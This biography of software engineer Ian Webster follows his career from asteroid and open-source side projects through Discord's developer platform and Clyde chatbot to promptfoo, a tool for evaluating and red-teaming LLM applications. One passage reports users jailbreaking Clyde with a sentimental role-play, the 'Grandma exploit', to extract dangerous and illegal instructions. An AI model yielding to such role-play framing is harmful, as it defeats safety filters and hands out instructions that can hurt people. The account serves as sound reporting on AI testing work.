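# Ian Webster: his career from open-source projects and Discord to promptfoo

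## Who is Ian Webster, and what jobs did he hold before Discord?

Ian Webster is a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area. He wrote promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing products built on AI language models, and in 2024 he founded a company around it with Michael D'Angelo. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy the company. Before promptfoo, he worked on hotel search, spacecraft, asteroid data and public-health software, then worked at the chat platform Discord.

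Most of what is known about Webster's early career comes from Webster himself, through his blog, his personal website, and a copy of his LinkedIn profile. Much of the rest comes from companies he worked for and organisations that funded those companies. News reports and US government pages independently confirm some points.

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on text that produces text in reply to text. An LLM application is a product that a developer builds around such a model by adding instructions, data and tools. A prompt is the text the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions. An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that runs chosen inputs through a model or application and scores the outputs. Red teaming means acting as an attacker or hostile user to find failures before release. Webster's tool, promptfoo, red-teams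 whole applications because a model that is safe alone can become vulnerable once developers add instructions, documents or tools, according to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Ian Webster*. Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change under a public licence, and Webster was releasing his work that way a decade before promptfoo.

### Dartmouth and Room 77

Webster studied computer science at Dartmouth College. The only source for his degree, an A.B., is Stackforce's *Ian W*, a copy of his LinkedIn profile. Webster (2013) wrote in *An analysis of my dreams over the past year* that he began a dream diary in spring 2012, "a year after I graduated college", so he finished in 2011. As a student, he did research that used Freebase, a public database of facts and the links between them, to analyse meaning in text. He had wanted to work on space since childhood, but felt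 he lacked the mathematics, physics and hardware for it.

His first job was at Room 77, a start-up in Mountain View, California. It ran a hotel metasearch site, which searched many booking services at once and showed their prices side by side. The profile lists his start date as January 2011, a few months before the graduation date given on the blog, so either he began before graduating or one of the dates is approximate. He rose to tech lead, in charge of a team of web and mobile engineers. As an early employee, he also set up systems that the other engineers used to deploy code, debug it, and run experiments on the site.

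Google licensed Room 77's software and hired some of its staff but did not buy the company, although Webster's biographies say that it did. *Google Strikes Licensing Deal For Hotel Booking Software* (Rodriguez, 2014) reported the licensing agreement in April 2014, and both companies confirmed it. Co-founder Calvin Yang and many of the engineers were also joining Google, according to a letter to Room 77's shareholders summarised in Bloomberg's *Google Licenses Room 77 Software in Mobile Travel-Booking Push*. Breaking Travel News' *Google signs up Room 77 for hotel booking expansion* reported that Room 77 kept its brand, websites, apps and patents.

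Room 77's chief executive, Drew Patterson, said in PhocusWire's *Room 77s CEO Drew Patterson Google to license our software* that the company would keep running its website and apps for consumers. He attributed Google's interest to software that found lower prices and checked more sources for available rooms. But Skift's *Room 77 Taps Google for an Exit Strategy of Sorts* said the start-up had basically given up on the standalone business after finding hotel metasearch much harder than it expected.

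### Planetary Resources and Google

By then Webster had probably left. In *What I learned from getting my side project acquired* (October 2013), he announced that he had accepted a software engineering job at Planetary Resources, starting in November. The start-up, which planned to mine asteroids for water and valuable materials, had bought his asteroid database, Asterank, earlier that year.

The LinkedIn copy doesn't list that job. It shows him working at Room 77 without a break until May 2014 and then going straight to Google.

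On this point the blog is better evidence, because Webster wrote it at the time and its details are consistent. At the end of 2013 Webster (2013) reported that he had moved to Seattle, near Planetary Resources' offices, and described "my full-time plunge into building spacecraft". He also used "we" when writing about a partnership between the company and NASA. Two years later Webster (2015) mentioned the satellite he had worked on there, and his personal site lists "Asteroid mining spacecraft and mission control software" under the company's name among his past work. All of this is his own testimony, but he probably would not have written it about a job he never took.

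When he left the spacecraft job is less clear. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, described him as an engineer at Google in April 2015. If the profile is right that he started at Google in May 2014, the spacecraft job lasted about half a year. The most likely explanation for the gap in the profile is that Webster counted a short job as part of the longer one before it. A leave of absence from Room 77 would also fit the dates. It is also unclear how he joined Google "following" the Room 77 deal if he had already gone to Seattle. He may have rejoined his old colleagues, who moved to Google a month before his listed start date.

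The satellite outlasted Webster's time at the company. He does not name it, but his account matches Arkyd 3, a space telescope about the size of a cookie jar. According to Physics Today's *Asteroid miners set to launch private space telescope* (2014), Planetary Resources built it as a test bed for finding asteroids with enough metal to mine at a profit, and planned to eventually launch ten telescopes. Arkyd 3 was to travel to the International Space Station on a cargo flight. The crew would then release it through the Japanese airlock so that the company could test its electronics and look for points of failure before building a larger telescope, according to Sacksteder's *Crowd-funding, tool tests to clear way for space resource collection* (2014).

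The Antares rocket carrying the first satellite failed in October 2014, destroying the satellite. Webster wrote in 2015 that a second launch "went fine". The second satellite reached orbit from the station.

The sources contain very little about Webster's work at Google. The profile lists two areas, local search (results for nearby places and businesses) and the quality of travel advertisements, and an end date of June 2016. FlowingData's remark confirms the employer but neither area. Travel ads would have been a natural assignment for him, since he had spent three years working on hotel prices. His long blog post about 2015 covers balloons, hackathons and dinosaur pictures, but not his work at Google.

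### AstroKit and Alioth

Webster kept working on space from outside the industry. He was already consulting by 2014, when he listed "Beware scope creep when consulting" among the year's lessons in *This year in side projects (2014)* (Webster, 2014). In 2015 he set up a company for this work, Alioth LLC, which consulted on space data and visualisation. There were minor legal and financial reasons to incorporate, but he wrote that it mostly helped clients feel they were dealing with "a real company and not some 25-year-old".

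NASA was the most important client. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Asteroid Grand Challenge and Citizenscience.gov* estimates that astronomers had found fewer than a tenth of the asteroids smaller than 300 metres across, and the agency wanted amateurs to help. Lea Shanley, who worked on the problem at NASA headquarters, found that the existing analysis software was complicated even for professional astronomers, so she designed a grant programme. In May, SpaceRef's *NASA Citizen science Asteroid Data, Education, and Tools (CADET)* (2015) carried the call for proposals, which asked for web-based tools that students and amateur astronomers could easily use.

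Webster won a two-year grant for a project called AstroKit. The programme produced two applications, AstroKit and CosmoQuest's Transient Tracker.

AstroKit deals with a basic problem in studying asteroids: nearly all of them look like a single point of light, even through a good telescope. But most asteroids are lumpy, and as one spins, the face it presents to the observer grows and shrinks, which changes how much sunlight it reflects. A graph of its brightness over time, called a light curve, rises and falls in a repeating pattern. The time between repeats gives the length of the asteroid's day, and the size of the swings gives a rough idea of how elongated it is.

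To make such a graph, an observer photographs the same asteroid many times over one or more nights, then measures its exact position in the sky (astrometry) and its brightness (photometry) in each image. The brightness readings, plotted in order of time, form the light curve. AstroKit's public code was meant to take these measurements and produce light curves in a web browser, using images that users uploaded. It relied on existing astronomy programs for some of the more demanding processing, including SExtractor, which finds and measures the light sources in an image. Webster's contribution was largely to put specialist methods behind an interface that amateurs could use, which is what NASA had asked for.

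Sources differ on his role on the grant. The copy of his LinkedIn profile lists him as "lead scientific & technical investigator" from December 2015 to April 2018, while his own website lists him as "Co-Investigator". At NASA, a co-investigator is a member of a research team led by a principal investigator. Both descriptions could be true if he led the technical work under someone else, but the website's description is safer to use.

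### Zenysis

Webster's last job before Discord grew out of a project in Ethiopia, where he spent two weeks in 2015 working with the University of California, San Francisco, and "a representative from the UN". They worked with the Ministry of Health on tools to analyse data for national healthcare decisions. He wrote that he could not go into detail, but that the team had made "a huge impact" and intended to continue working with the government.

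His post does not mention Zenysis Technologies, which he co-founded in August of that year according to the LinkedIn copy. The link between the post and the company is inferred but fairly strong. His co-founder, Jonathan Stambolis, was a former adviser to Australia's ambassador to the United Nations, according to Wellfound's *Zenysis*, so he is an obvious candidate for the unnamed UN representative. Zenysis also went on to work for the same ministry, Ethiopia's Federal Ministry of Health. It received $1.75 million in 2016 for tools to query health information across several national databases, according to the Gates Foundation's *Zenysis Technologies Inc* (2016). The foundation's *Zenysis Technologies Inc* (2017) lists a further $2.87 million to bring in new sources of data and train the ministry's staff.

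*Daily Markup 533* (2022), from the investor 500 Global, tells the story from the side of the other founder, Stambolis. It says the Ebola crisis of 2014 moved him to act, after he had seen developing countries struggle with emergencies while working as a diplomat. The two accounts are compatible, since Stambolis had the motive and the contacts, and the Ethiopian project gave the founders a first government to work with.

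Zenysis went through Y Combinator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice in return for a stake, in winter 2016. Y Combinator's *Zenysis* lists Stambolis as chief executive and Webster as chief technology officer. If the dates in the LinkedIn copy are right, Webster was at Google, at Zenysis and on the NASA grant at the same time for the first half of that year. The Google end date may be wrong, or he may have been in the process of leaving.

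A health ministry might keep clinic reports in one system, medicine stocks in another, budgets in a third and survey results in spreadsheets, with different formats and different names for the same district. Zenysis's software combines these records and makes them comparable, so officials can ask questions that involve more than one system. It also checks the data for gaps and implausible values, and can send an alert when the figures suggest an outbreak or a shortage.

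Zenysis' *Transforming Health System Performance with Big Data and Advanced Analytics* (2019) gives an example from Togo's malaria programme. Officials there used the software to compare the amount of malaria medicine sent to each district with the number of confirmed cases, which they had never been able to do before. They found that some districts were getting more than they needed and others less. The hard part was making the two sets of records comparable, since the calculation itself is simple.

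It is difficult to judge how much good this did, because the most impressive figures come from the company. Zenysis estimated that better targeting saved Ethiopia $30 million on a nationwide measles vaccination campaign, but did not show how it reached that number. In Gavi's *Q&A with Jonathan Stambolis, CEO of Zenysis Technologies* (2020), Stambolis said that a data-driven response to cholera in Mozambique in 2019 had helped cut new cases from 400 a day to zero in less than a month. But that response also included vaccines, so the software's contribution is unknown. Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, was also a partner of the company.

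Accounts from people who used the software are less dramatic but more persuasive. Cheney (2021), in *Zenysis aims to be government 'operating system' in low-income nations*, reported from Rwanda, where the national health agency had kept separate tracking systems for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. One team found that an analysis of malaria data now took minutes instead of two days. Staff had also used the software to find and remove double reporting that would have skewed their figures. A Zenysis vice president told Cheney that technology was "the easy part" compared with the diplomacy and the changes in habit that a government needed before it would use the results. Data-sharing agreements alone were taking about nine months.

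According to his profile, Webster ran all of the engineering at Zenysis, from hiring the team to building the data pipelines, and dealt directly with the governments that used the product. He joined Discord in January 2020, but his profile lists him at Zenysis until July 2024, with a single entry for his roles as chief technology officer and board director. He probably stayed on the board after giving up the daily work.

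## What did he build on his own, and what did he learn from it?

Asterank, an asteroid database that Planetary Resources bought in 2013, helped Webster's early career more than any of his other side projects. He also built a browser extension that revealed paywalled articles, a free text-message service, a globe of the ancient Earth and a tool for drawing charts. He gave away the code for all of these.

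### Asterank

Webster started Asterank in May 2012, days after Planetary Resources announced that it would mine asteroids. He recalled that the press was printing wild guesses about what an asteroid might be worth and that nobody was working through the asteroid catalogue methodically. He wrote the first version in a café in Mountain View on a free weekend afternoon.

Asterank ranks asteroids by how much a miner might earn from them. Most of its data comes from two public catalogues, one from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and one from the Minor Planet Center. Asterank's *About* outlines how the software values an asteroid. It starts with the asteroid's mass and its spectral type, a class that astronomers assign from the light it reflects. The type suggests what the asteroid contains. For example, a C-type is rich in carbon, and an S-type is stony. Data from meteorites and a few well-known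 asteroids help make the guess more realistic. Asterank then prices the contents at current market rates.

A valuable asteroid may be too hard to reach, so Asterank also scores accessibility. This score depends mainly on delta-v, the total change in speed that a spacecraft needs for the trip. Asteroids that stay at a fairly steady distance from the Sun also score higher. The profit estimate combines value and accessibility, and deducts mining costs as a flat percentage of the value.

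In 2012 Asterank's most profitable asteroid was 253 Mathilde, a C-type about 53 kilometres across, according to Universe Today's *The Most Profitable Asteroid Is*. Asterank valued it at over $100 trillion, with an estimated profit of $9.53 trillion. The most cost-effective was 2000 BM19, which is less than a kilometre wide but passes close to Earth, with an estimated profit of $3.55 trillion.

Nobody could have collected these sums, because prices would have collapsed long before anyone sold that much metal. A hundred trillion dollars was more than the world's economic output for the year. The flat percentage for mining costs was a guess, since nobody had ever mined an asteroid.

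Webster himself warned that most asteroids have no spectral classification, so a method that relies on spectral type has little data to use. He told Universe Today that completely accurate figures were "currently impossible" and that the site was mainly meant to educate and inspire. Asterank's accessibility scores agree with a 2012 study from Caltech's Keck Institute for Space Studies. That agreement supports the site's estimates of how hard asteroids are to reach, but not its estimates of what they are worth.

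His only promotion at launch was a post on Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote on links. It got 2 points, which he blamed on his "awful linkbait title". Universe Today, a space news site, covered Asterank anyway, and the leaders of Planetary Resources were among the people who contacted him afterwards.

Webster then spent months emailing people who might help, including NASA scientists, space bloggers and the professor from his introductory astronomy course. Each email briefly described the project, reported its latest success and asked for something specific. If someone didn't reply, he tried again about a month later. He sometimes put a unique code in the link to Asterank so he could see who had clicked it, even if they never wrote back.

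Meanwhile Asterank grew into a set of astronomy tools, with 3D views of orbits and programs that collected data from other sites. Webster entered it in the 2013 Space Apps Challenge, a weekend hackathon, where he added images of the sky. Planetary Resources bought it about 13 months after that first afternoon. Webster dates the acquisition to May 2013 in some places but says he signed the papers in June, so he and the company probably agreed on the deal in May. He doesn't give a price in his account of the sale.

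ConsenSys, a blockchain company, acquired Asterank's buyer, Planetary Resources, in October 2018, according to SpaceRef. Asterank is still online, and Webster still maintains it.

### Asterank Discover

In 2013 Webster added Asterank Discover, which asked volunteers to find asteroids in old photographs. Telescopes had been photographing the sky for decades, and computers had searched the pictures for moving dots, but no person had looked at most of them. Some astronomers told Webster that the software missed more than half of the asteroids. The programs had to be cautious because smudges, streaks and faulty pixels can all look like asteroids. Small, faint objects were the easiest to miss.

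The app worked like this:

1. Asterank's software grouped observations of the same patch of sky taken within about 30 minutes of each other, and fetched the matching images. Asterank's public code shows that they came from NEAT, a NASA asteroid survey.
2. The app played the images as a short animation. Stars stay still from one frame to the next, while an asteroid moves.
3. The volunteer marked anything interesting and flagged images that were too poor to use.
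4. New volunteers began with a few control images. The app then moved on to unknown images and to those with too few reviews, and slipped in another control from time to time.
5. The app recorded each volunteer's history, so that Webster could decide how much to trust their answers.

Volunteers reviewed over 35,000 images in about two months. They reached 100,000 in late October 2013 and had passed 115,000 by the end of the year. Webster's personal site now lists a total of over 250,000.

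They also marked hundreds of possible asteroids. Webster called this a significant contribution to science, but by the autumn of 2013 he had not yet proved it by calculating an orbit for each candidate and checking that it made sense. The counts show that people were willing to do the work, but not how many new asteroids they found.

Planetary Resources then folded the app into Asteroid Zoo, a larger project with NASA and Zooniverse. The Zooniverse site had already run successful volunteer projects on galaxies and icy objects. The Catalina Sky Survey supplied better images, which its home institution, LPL, confirmed in *CSS and Planetary Resources to Crowdsource Asteroid Detection*. Asteroid Zoo launched in June 2014, according to a press release listed by SpaceNews.

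### AdDetector

In August 2014, while working at Google, Webster released AdDetector, an extension for Chrome and Firefox. It put a red banner above native advertising, which is articles that an advertiser has paid for but that look like ordinary journalism. Readers could dismiss the banner and keep reading.

Webster admitted that he tended to skim past the small "sponsored" labels himself. He told Petulla (2014), in *AdDetector*, that he wanted to push publishers towards better labelling. The banner would tell readers nothing new if a page was already clearly labelled, but if the label was poor, they would realise that "they've been tricked".

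AdDetector used rules written for particular sites. On the *New York Times* site, it flagged any article that loaded content from ad-assets.nytimes.com, according to gHacks' *AdDetector reveals sponsored posts on websites you visit*. Other rules checked for small labels or hidden markers in a page's code. Mashable was the hardest site to cover because it had changed its labels over the years. Some of its sponsored articles also had no sign of a sponsor in the HTML, the code that sets out a page, so Webster had to look through the variables in the site's JavaScript instead.

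The weakness of this approach is that a rule can stop working unnoticed when a publisher redesigns its site. Webster therefore wrote a test suite that automatically detected changes that made the rules less accurate. According to the instructions Webster (2014) published with the code, the suite ran on PhantomJS, a windowless browser that a program can control.

AdDetector covered 13 sites at first. Webster (2014) reported in *AdDetector since its launch* that within weeks it covered more than 100, largely because other people contributed rules, and had about 15,000 installs. A trade article that September put downloads in the tens of thousands, but Webster still gave the lower figure in December.

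Webster wrote that publishers and journalists "universally" accepted the need for more transparency, and that some publishers had asked him to add their sites to AdDetector. The people quoted in *5 Major Publishers React to AdDetector* (Petulla, 2014) were more divided. Sebastian Tomich, who ran advertising at the *New York Times*, thought native advertising was already very transparent and called its banner clunky. Brian Morrissey, editor-in-chief of Digiday, liked the idea but said that AdDetector seemed to have marked all of his site's articles as advertising.

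The most useful criticism came from Tessa Gould, who ran native advertising at the *Huffington Post*. She found that AdDetector mostly worked, but pointed out two gaps. It could make a weak label obvious, but it needed some trace of a disclosure to find an article, so it missed the worst offenders, publishers that disclosed nothing. It also worked only on the article page, after the reader had already clicked.

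In August, Webster said he planned to maintain AdDetector and build a community around it. By the end of December he had stopped, because of "potential conflicts with my full-time job". He didn't explain further, but Google makes most of its money from advertising. He believed the extension had already influenced how publishers handled native ads. The only evidence for this is his own account of the people who contacted him.

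The extension then gradually became less reliable. Its test suite could find broken rules, but somebody still had to fix them. The Chrome Web Store lists *AdDetector* as last updated in June 2015, with about 1,000 users. In October 2017, one user reported there that it no longer flagged articles they knew to be sponsored.

### Textbelt

In 2012, Webster started Textbelt, which lets software send text messages. He found the existing services too complicated, with extra charges for phone numbers and minimum spends. Textbelt avoided those costs by sending emails to special addresses that mobile carriers already provided for phone numbers. An email sent to one of these addresses arrives on the phone as a text. Webster ran a public server that anyone could use for free and published the code for people who preferred to run their own.

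By the end of 2014 the public server was sending about 30,000 texts a month. Webster had barely worked on it that year, except to add carriers when people asked for them. The server limited how much each person could send, but some people kept sending messages nonstop after reaching the limit. He thought these messages were probably spam and worried they would make the service less reliable for everyone else.

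His worry proved justified the next year. Textbelt's volume rose to 50,000 texts in October 2015, then fell sharply in November when some carriers blocked the service and he was slow to respond. By then he had heard from doctors' offices and a police department that used it, but other people were using it to spam friends, enemies and strangers. He wrote that he would eventually have to close it or start charging.

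Webster chose to charge for Textbelt. The free public service ended in 2017, and the new version paid carriers to deliver each message. In *About Textbelt*, Webster gives spam and blocking by carriers as the reasons. Textbelt's documentation gives a more flattering explanation: carriers blocked the free server because it was "too popular". Both are probably true, since a carrier receiving a flood of email from one server has little reason to separate wanted messages from spam.

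Charging helped because texts no longer depended on a free route that carriers could close, and spammers had to pay for every message. There is still a free allowance, now one text a day.

### Old continents, space graphics and charts

Webster started Dinosaur Pictures in 2015, after looking for dinosaur pictures online and deciding that there was no good site for them. He first hired a freelancer to choose images, then wrote software to collect them and added data from palaeontology databases.

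He built Ancient Earth, a globe that shows how the continents have moved, to bring search traffic to the dinosaur site. That didn't really work, but the globe went viral. Webster writes in *Become a sponsor to Ian Webster* that it has had 7.2 million visits.

A later version lets people enter an address and see where that spot was up to 750 million years ago. Webster told CNN, in remarks quoted by ScienceAlert, that the software converts the address into coordinates, then uses a model of how the Earth's plates moved to trace the point back in time. He relied on other people's science, using maps from the geologist Christopher Scotese and adapting GPlates, a program that geologists use to study plate movements. The globe shows Washington's National Mall almost next to Mauritania 240 million years ago, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Map Lets You Plug in Your Address*.

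As with Asterank, Webster warned people not to take the globe's precision too seriously. He had found that plate models could give very different answers, and chose one that was widely cited and went back the furthest in time. Rivera noted in *On the Map*, for the American Association of Geographers, that the globe also uses an old version of Scotese's atlas.

Several of these projects needed the same 3D graphics, so Webster turned the shared code into a library called Spacekit. A programmer gives it the numbers that describe an object's orbit, and it draws the object moving through space. Spacekit's documentation lists Asterank, Ancient Earth and a site about meteor showers among the projects the code came from.

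Webster built QuickChart because Google was about to shut down Image Charts, a service that turned a web address into a picture of a chart. Developers used Image Charts in emails and other places that can't run JavaScript, which most charting software requires. Webster announced QuickChart on 6 March 2019, eight days before the shutdown, in *Important*, a thread on Google's forum for chart developers.

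Google's format packed numbers into codes that were almost impossible to read. In *Building a Replacement for Google Image Charts*, Webster explained that he instead used the format of Chart.js, a charting library that many programmers already knew. A user puts the chart's description in a web address, and QuickChart's server draws the chart and sends back an image. He released the code so that users would not be stranded again if one company closed its service.

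QuickChart was free without limits at first. It now also has paid plans and has generated over 4 billion images, according to QuickChart's *Generate chart images with a simple, open API*. The free service generates 60 million charts a month, according to Webster's sponsorship page.

Textbelt had about 3,100 stars in March 2025 on GitHub, where programmers star projects they like or want to find again. QuickChart had 1,800 and SpaceKit 538. Textbelt was ahead even though its free public server had closed eight years earlier, because people could still run the code themselves.

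### His advice on side projects

Webster published most of his advice in 2013 and 2014, before QuickChart existed. His most confident advice was to be persistent. He called regular emails the biggest single factor in Asterank's success, and told readers not to take silence personally. He also admitted that he usually lost interest in a project after a couple of weeks. Asterank was the only one he had stuck with for more than a year.

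He was less impressed by publicity. A burst of visitors from social media had helped Asterank get started, but most of them didn't care about the product and soon left. He still thought publicity was worth seeking more than once. Asterank Discover got 5 points on Hacker News, but a later blog post about it reached the front page. A simple contact form was more valuable than he expected, and brought him job opportunities, interviews and conference invitations.

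His rule on code was to "open source everything you can", because it made a project more transparent and attracted people who could improve it, such as those who contributed rules to AdDetector. The advice has limits, as with Textbelt, because running a free server for strangers costs much more than giving away code and attracts abuse.

At the end of 2014 he added that good things "build very slowly" and are usually the unsexy projects. His later record mostly supports this. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote about AdDetector within weeks, but he dropped it within months. Textbelt and QuickChart do dull jobs for other programmers, and both became lasting paid services. Ancient Earth is the obvious exception, a viral hit that people kept visiting.

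He also advised people to build a lot and release it unfinished, which is hard to reconcile with sticking to one thing. He had done this since his teens, when he began writing software that automated online games and eventually had 30,000 users. He also entered many hackathons. His personal site uses the word "winner" loosely, applying it to a crop-monitoring project that came third at TechCrunch Disrupt and a meeting tool that was a finalist at YC Hacks. At the end of 2015, after working on more than a dozen projects that year, he planned to focus in 2016.

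## What did he do at Discord, from bots to the Clyde chatbot?

Webster joined Discord in January 2020 to work on its developer platform, the tools and application programming interfaces (APIs) that let outside programmers build on the company's chat service. He later moved to products built on language models, including the Clyde chatbot. Stackforce lists him as senior engineering manager for apps and the API until November 2023, then as senior staff software engineer until July 2024.

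Webster wrote in *Promptfoo Raises $5M to Fix Vulnerabilities in AI Applications* that he "started the Platform Ecosystem org" at Discord, and he told a conference in 2024 that he had also started the developer relations team, which supports outside programmers. A Discord product manager named Mason confirmed part of this by telling bot developers about "a new team" for bots and the API. Another of the organisation's leaders was Justin Beckwith, who joined around the start of 2022 and was directing its engineering when Software Engineering Daily (2024) interviewed him that December.

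### Bots and slash commands

People on Discord gather in communities called servers, each with channels for different subjects. A bot is a program with its own Discord account. It might play music, run a game or ban people who break the rules.

For years, a bot kept a connection open to Discord, received the messages in its channels, and searched them for a command such as "!play". People had to know or guess the exact wording. If three music bots in one community all used "play", each needed a different symbol in front of the word. The developer also had to write code to interpret whatever people typed after the command.

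Slash commands moved much of that work to Discord:

1. The developer defines a command and the inputs it takes. Each input has a type, such as a user, a channel, a whole number or a piece of text.
2. Someone types "/" and sees a menu of the commands available in that community.
3. They choose a command and fill in the inputs, and Discord checks that each one is of the right type.
4. Discord sends the developer's program an event containing the command and its inputs, and the program replies.

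Discord illustrated the benefit of inputs with defined data types using the example of a moderator who has to ban either Mason or Máson. A bot that reads chat has to match the name in the message to the right person. With a slash command, the event includes the ID of the account the moderator chose.

Discord can also deliver the event as an ordinary web request, so a simple bot no longer needs a permanent connection. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Making a Discord bot with PHP* (Willison, 2024) that this made bots much easier to write. Web requests also helped developers of large bots, who could release new code by restarting a web server instead of reconnecting hundreds of processes.

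The change reduced how much conversation bots could read by requiring special permission for access to the text of messages. Discord set 1 September 2022 as the final switchover date for verified bots, which have a tick beside their names, and warned users that parts of an app might stop working if its developer hadn't switched by then. Unverified bots could keep using text commands. According to Discord's current documentation, most bots don't need the permission, since they still receive direct messages and any message that mentions them.

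Webster's profile lists bot interface design, developer tools and the wider collection of apps among his responsibilities at Discord. Discord's announcement of slash commands does not name him, and many people clearly worked on them.

Discord's official developer community grew from over 100,000 members in 2022 to 250,000 near the end of 2023. By then, according to Discord, the developer relations team was hosting quarterly briefings on platform changes, and the community had held a building contest and sessions where developers reviewed each other's apps.

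### Clyde

Outside developers brought AI to Discord before the company built much of its own. By March 2023, more than 30 million people a month were using AI apps there, according to Discord (2023), and the platform's largest community, with over 13 million members, belonged to the image generator Midjourney. That month Discord announced three experimental AI features. One alerted moderators to messages that might break a community's rules, another summarised conversations that people had missed, and the third was a chatbot called Clyde.

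Webster moved to LLM products around this time. In 2024 he said he had made the move "about a year ago", but he had probably begun working with generative AI earlier. In its March announcement, Discord also released the code for Avatar Remix, a bot that alters profile pictures with an image model, which Webster lists among his projects on his personal site. Anjney Midha, later a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of his colleagues in this early work and discussed it with him in *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (Webster and Midha, 2024).

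Clyde was already the name of a simple Discord bot that alerted people to their errors. The new version ran on OpenAI's technology and could recommend playlists and post animated images. People could type "@Clyde" and a question in any channel of a community with the feature, or hold a long conversation with it alongside their friends. Discord limited it to messages sent directly to it or posted in a thread it had created, and said that OpenAI could not train its general models on Discord users' data.

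Webster described Clyde as an agent with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web search, on its own. With RAG, the model answers from documents fetched for each question.

Unlike a slash command, which accepts only the inputs its developer has defined, Clyde accepted anything people typed. Within weeks, some users got past its safety filters by asking it to play a sentimental role, and it gave them dangerous and illegal instructions. The OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023) records the incident. Webster said that the trick began on Discord and that he was "victim number one". He had dealt with spammers abusing Textbelt before, but this time the product itself was producing the harmful text.

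Clyde lasted less than nine months. On 16 November 2023, users noticed an update to its support page saying Discord would switch it off by 1 December, according to Dexerto's *Discord’s OpenAI powered chatbot Clyde is officially shutting down* (2023). The notice thanked users for their feedback but gave no reason for the shutdown. Webster's title changed from manager to engineer the same month, which may be a coincidence.

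Webster has said that Clyde "launched to over two hundred million users". That figure describes the size of the rollout, not how many people used Clyde, and it is generous even for the rollout. Discord had 150 million monthly users in total when it announced the chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Discord is reinventing its mascot Clyde as an OpenAI AI chatbot*. Clyde began in a limited number of communities, and Engadget's *Discord is already killing Clyde, its experimental OpenAI chatbot* (2023) reported that it didn't seem to have reached everyone. Webster's figure matches a later count of Discord's monthly users, which a podcast transcribed by Podchaser gives as over 200 million. An investor's blurb for another podcast, a16z's *Why Social Engineering Now Works on Machines*, makes a much larger claim, that 200 million people "systematically dismantle" his AI agent.

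### Small tests, run often

In his talk *Iterating on LLM apps at scale* at the 2024 AI Engineer World's Fair, Webster explained how his team tested its AI products (Webster, 2024). He said that the need to satisfy colleagues responsible for security, law, safety and sometimes policy repeatedly held up launches, and that the models had not been the hard part of launching Clyde. These colleagues wanted to know how likely the product was to do harm, so the team needed a way to measure that risk before release.

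His main advice was to treat evals like unit tests, the short checks that programmers write for individual parts of a program. Clyde's moderation would get its own eval, and so would each tool Clyde could use. Developers could also add one large test of the whole system, but he recommended keeping most tests small, fast and preferably deterministic, meaning that code alone can decide whether an output passes.

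If a chatbot with web search gives the wrong score for last night's match, it may never have searched, or it may have found the right page and misread it. A test of the final answer can't distinguish between the two, so Webster used one set of tests to check whether the model decided to search and another to check whether it could summarise web pages the team had saved in advance. Because the saved pages never change, a new failure in the second set must come from the model or its prompt. Neither set would catch a search that returned the wrong page, which is one reason to keep the larger test as well.

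In his best-known example, Discord wanted its chatbot to sound casual. Webster's team simply checked whether each reply began with a lower-case letter, rather than training a classifier to judge tone or asking another language model to grade each reply. He informally estimated that this got them more than 80% of the way for about 1% of the work.

As a hypothetical example of such a check, suppose a team compares two prompts for a chatbot. Prompt A tells it to be informal, and prompt B also includes a few sample replies in the right style. The team sends the chatbot the same 200 messages under each prompt. Separately, it asks 50 factual questions under each prompt and checks the answers by hand.

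| Invented results | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies starting in lower case | 124 of 200 (62%) | 182 of 200 (91%) |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 45 of 50 (90%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |

Prompt B scores 29 percentage points higher on the lower-case check. If the prompts were equal, chance would produce a gap of more than about 8 points only one time in twenty, so the team can be confident that B changed the chatbot's style. With 20 messages instead of 200, that threshold would be about 26 points, and a 29-point gap would be much less convincing.

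But the check measures only one habit of casual writing, starting with a lowercase letter. A relaxed reply fails if it starts with someone's name, an emoji or the word "I", while a stiff one that starts "per my previous message" passes. Replies in Japanese always fail, because Japanese script has no lower case. A developer could score 100% by adding a line of code that lowercases the first letter of every reply, without making the chatbot any more casual.

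The check also doesn't measure accuracy, and Prompt B was less accurate in this example. In *Clyde AI seems to be growing worse*, a post on Discord's support forum, a user complained that attempts to make the chatbot more talkative had made its answers less accurate. One complaint can't establish the cause, but it shows why a team that adopts a simple check for tone needs a separate one for facts.

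Webster thought habits mattered more than any particular metric. He wanted developers to run evals on their own computers dozens of times a day, without depending on a cloud service. Every pull request (a proposed code change) had an eval, and in the simplest cases the developer pasted in a link to the results. The team ran these evals with promptfoo, which Webster had introduced in *An open-source framework for prompt engineering* (Webster, 2023) while Clyde was still running.

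The team kept its prompts in Git, which programmers use to record changes to their code. A small change to a prompt's wording can alter a chatbot's behaviour as much as a change in the software, so it helps to know which version was live when a problem started and to be able to restore the previous one. Colleagues who didn't program could turn settings on and off through a basic internal app.

Once a product was live, the team sent its measurements to Datadog, the monitoring service Discord already used for everything else. Some of the measurements came from language models that graded live replies, so Webster was not against that method, but he didn't want it to be the default during development.

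Webster would have liked to turn real conversations into new test cases, but Discord never did because of privacy and other constraints. Instead, the team collected examples from employees who used the products internally and from public posts about them on Twitter and Reddit. This protected users but skewed the tests toward funny or shocking replies, which people tend to post. A dull mistake that thousands of users saw might never have reached the test set.

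### Working around the models of 2023

The team developed some of its methods to deal with the weaknesses and prices of the models it had. One was a fix for Clyde's drifting personality. In very long conversations, cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama gradually stopped following their standing instructions and began to sound like ordinary ChatGPT, which Webster said people hated.

In response, the team had GPT-4, a stronger model, write occasional replies, chosen at random. A chatbot rereads the conversation each time it answers, so its earlier replies act as examples of how to talk. A run of bland replies makes more of them likely, and a good one from GPT-4 probably helped the cheaper model return to character. Webster compared the GPT-4 replies to the bumpers in a bowling alley.

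Webster said "I don't know if that's a smart thing to do", but that it had worked okay. He reported no comparison with conversations that lacked the GPT-4 replies, and didn't say how often the team inserted them. The technique made sense only because the cheap models drifted out of character and GPT-4 cost too much to use for everything.

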